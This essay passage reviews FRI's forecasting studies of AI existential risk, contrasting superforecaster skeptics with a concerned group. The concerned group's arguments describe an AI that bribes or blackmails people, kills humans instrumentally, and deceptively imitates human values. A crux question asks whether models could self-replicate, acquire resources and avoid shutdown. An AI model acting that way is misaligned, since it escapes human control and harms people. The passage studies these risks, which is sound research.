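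If intersubjective accuracy is a sign of good judgement, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody has shown the same for long-range ones. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

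A more basic objection is that these scores measure how well people predict opinions rather than events. Someone who correctly sees a danger that most people miss will score poorly if they assume that others see it too. The 2022 proposal acknowledges that such scores are less solid than real outcomes and recommends caution until they prove useful, for example by helping to predict things that researchers can check.

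Not all the forecasters with the best records give low estimates. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus, which had both done especially well in recent contests, gave higher probabilities for AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they shared the higher estimates themselves.

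### Why neither side gave way

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why participants failed to agree. If participants had weighed each new piece of evidence as probability theory requires, months of discussion should have brought their views closer together. Their failure to converge is less puzzling if people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong.

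The article bases this explanation on two findings about the people most convinced of the risk from AI. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Both findings fit it, since exaggerating is less risky for a forecaster on a question about 2100 than on one about 2024.

But both have other possible explanations. If AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable, a careful forecaster would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And people of all opinions tend to assume that others think as they do, so overestimating how worried others are doesn't necessarily mean that someone has misjudged AI.

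The superforecasters did not change their forecasts much either, and nothing that happened in 2022 could prove them wrong about 2100. If the absence of feedback lets worried people look only for alarming evidence, it should also let unworried people look only for reassuring evidence. One could test this by checking whether the least worried participants underestimated other people's forecasts. The superforecasters could reply that they had heard the experts' arguments, found them speculative and were right not to change their forecasts. The experts could say the same about the superforecasters' counterarguments, so the fact that neither group moved much does not show whether its reasons were good.

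Some causes may have been more ordinary. Participants recalled that they had been working for months and had lost energy by the time the two groups met. One thought comment threads were a poor way to settle such complicated questions and wished for calls instead. Another suspected that teams had become tribal, and that the experts were biased towards high estimates and the superforecasters towards low ones. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread over too many questions and had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks.

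### Which numbers to use

In the interview, Karger declined to choose between the groups. Superforecasters deserve more trust, Karger said, if the future resembles the world in which they built their track record, and experts deserve more if technology is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. Averaging the two groups' forecasts is not obviously safer, because the truth may lie outside the range of both. People may be unable to tell a probability of 1% from one in a million, and if so, both groups' forecasts could be far too high. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

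Karger suggests that anyone making a decision try both sets of numbers. If the decision stays the same, the disagreement does not matter for that decision. If it changes, as it does in Clancy's study of scientific progress, the decision-maker should be less confident in the conclusion. Karger also expected the short-run results to be muddled and thought experts might do better on AI, which is roughly what FRI found a year later.

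AI models now provide a third set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chances of various catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, reads the results, and submits a probability with a short explanation. Because models don't get tired, FRI can ask them about many more dates and levels of severity than it could ask a person.

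FRI reports that the best of these models approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such ordinary questions. But researchers can soon check the answers to those questions, so the models' record has the same limit as the superforecasters'. Even if no catastrophe happened by 2030, that would be little evidence of whether either group's forecasts for 2100 were accurate.

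The models also seem to share the superforecasters' weakness at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. FRI also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, but in its tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models also search the web for evidence and may find the published estimates of the same experts and superforecasters, so their agreement with either group would not be independent support for that group's estimates.

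## What did the follow-up on AI risk find?

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two groups had not argued for long enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and doubted that they could absorb these in a couple of months of discussion while answering a dozen other questions. Others suspected instead that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views.

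FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree look together for the evidence that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or have different worldviews that go beyond AI. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

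### Eight weeks of argument

The study ran in April and May 2023. FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 members of the "concerned group" were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended the first candidates.

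The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which were nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk.

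FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. The funder also had a role in recruitment, so the concerned group may represent one school of thought about AI risk better than others.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so they also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill most people, not just about whether a few would survive.

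Outside events explained a good deal of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic, who had started at 0.000001%, realised that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing this forecast, almost certainly upwards. This skeptic multiplied the estimate by ten, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

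Such limited changes in belief are not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What each side argued

The skeptics mainly argued that extinction by 2100 would take a long series of failures. Someone would have to build an AI far more capable than people, its goals would have to conflict with human survival, people would have to fail to control it, and it would have to kill everyone, including those in remote places. Skeptics expected society to react strongly to early warnings. Several also thought AI could not cause extinction without great advances in robotics, which they did not expect this century.

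Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems, or by bribing or blackmailing people. They expected progress to speed up once AI could do AI research. They also doubted that society would respond well, because competition rewards incautious companies and nobody knew how to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend.

Much of the disagreement was about which goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would serve only a small share of possible goals. An AI that was indifferent to people might leave them alone, and one skeptic noted that humanity has never tried to hunt down every cockroach. Other skeptics said that violence and deception are inefficient ways to get things done, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

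The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, one of the ideas in Field's survey. They argued that, whatever its final goal, an AI might kill people because they threatened its plans, or as a side effect of using the resources they need to live. One concerned participant, given the alias Stella, argued that limiting a system's goals would not reliably prevent this. Even if it did, a system made safe by limits on what it could do might be too weak to stop an unlimited one built by someone else. Stella also doubted that training on human data would be enough. A person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal, and an AI could likewise imitate people in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones.

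Teshi, another concerned participant, thought that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. In a hypothetical case where each outcome requires four independent events with a 50% chance each, the first method puts the probability of extinction at about 6% and the second at about 94%. Choosing which outcome to break into steps can therefore affect the estimate more than the probability of any single step.

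At the end of the study, participants named the best arguments on both sides. Their summaries of the other side's case mostly matched that side's own account, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. However, Teshi, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said the skeptics' summaries left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which is a large omission if Teshi was correct.

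The report calls its evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. But the study makes it unlikely that more time and better reading alone would have brought the XPT's superforecasters to agree with the experts.

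### Looking for a question that would settle it

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four.

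FRI then scored the questions in two ways. The "value of information" is how much a person can expect the answer to change their estimate. A question about an event that would transform their view scores low if they think the event almost certainly won't happen. The "value of discrimination" is how much the answer can be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, and is negative if they would end up further apart. Both measures use a logarithmic scale, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

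The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

The report works through the example of Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

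| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities that evaluators will find the abilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The report gives 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, and the difference is too large to come from rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues probably calculated the percentage on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points, since their figures for another pair have the same discrepancy.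 About 95% of the disagreement would remain on either calculation.

Yael does not expect to become less worried on average. If we use Yael's own 31.5% probability that evaluators will find something, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only if we use the combined probability, which is lower and so gives more weight to the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

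The medians follow a similar pattern. If evaluators found none of these abilities, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%. If they found them, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic thought such a finding only 1% likely. Some concerned participants would worry more after such a finding because dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would worry less because the tests had worked and governments might act.

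A skeptic's estimate was unlikely to move much in any case. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

For each side, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more, the median skeptic would go up to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not move. The question about alignment researchers was therefore the most likely to push the two sides further apart. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, something would have happened to justify it.

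Some popular topics mattered very little. The median person on each side would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### How reliable are these answers?

People may be poor at predicting how they would react to future events. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe if these disasters happened was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which meant that the disasters now lowered the group's estimate of the risk instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

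Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to change their estimates only a little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study, partly because of political developments that spring.

The wording of the questions also caused problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked how hard the test of avoiding shutdown was meant to be, since moving a leading model to new hardware might take a team of human engineers. James, a skeptic, objected that a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form. If skeptics imagined a harmless case and concerned participants imagined a frightening one, their answers would differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

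With only 22 participants, chance also greatly affected the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from this group to see which results held up. A few of the highest-ranked questions stayed near the top, but much of the remaining order was noise.

### A crux that AI has since resolved

One question asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI has solved two Millennium Prize problems. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, the OpenAI result mentioned earlier. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code, and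 independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

The question required AI to have supplied the key pieces of a solution. MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge guided the search for the proof but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The skeptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the skeptics' forecast by two to one. On the XPT questions about AI benchmarks, by contrast, the experts had been closer. The skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it did not. If participants reacted as they had predicted, one of the most striking advances in AI since 2023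 should have barely changed the skeptics' estimate and slightly lowered the concerned group's. These were ten-minute forecasts, though, and FRI did not collect detailed reasons for them.

### The same dangers at different dates

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both expected "powerful AI", which surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

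Skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few percent of tasks might be important and remain difficult, as they have for self-driving cars. AI might take much longer to develop physical skills than cognitive ones, and it would need physical skills to control resources in the real world. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

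FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in the typical person's well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median probability that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes in each period.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
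| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the skeptics thus gave bad outcomes a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. (The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to about 40%, because medians of different answers need not be consistent with one another.)

This agreement comes partly from grouping very different outcomes together. Almost all of the skeptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 comes from scenarios in which people survive but live badly, such as under a surveillance state. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, while the concerned group's add up to 15.5%. Still, a low forecast for 2100 does not necessarily mean that the forecaster thinks AI is safe. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

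The two sides also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. However, learning the answer would not bring their views on AI risk closer, because people on both sides disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

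### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Rosenberg and colleagues thought many of these disputes came from different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually turn out wrong. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species. They argued that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived, so people should expect to be in danger once AI is much more capable than they are. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon be gone, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent than itself.

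The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about why. One thought it followed from the group's position, since people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would happen and can't just point to the historical record, as people who expect continuity can.

Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. In this reader's view, if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, its supporters should treat that as a strong sign that it is not good enough. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

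The first part of that reply is weaker because FRI didn't choose the skeptics at random. It chose people who had already spent months in the XPT hearing arguments about AI risk and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than the average superforecaster.

The worldview explanation is based mostly on FRI's interpretation of the discussions. If it is correct, concerned participants should also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, attachment to a particular conclusion would be a more likely explanation. FRI has proposed testing this in other debates and checking whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.
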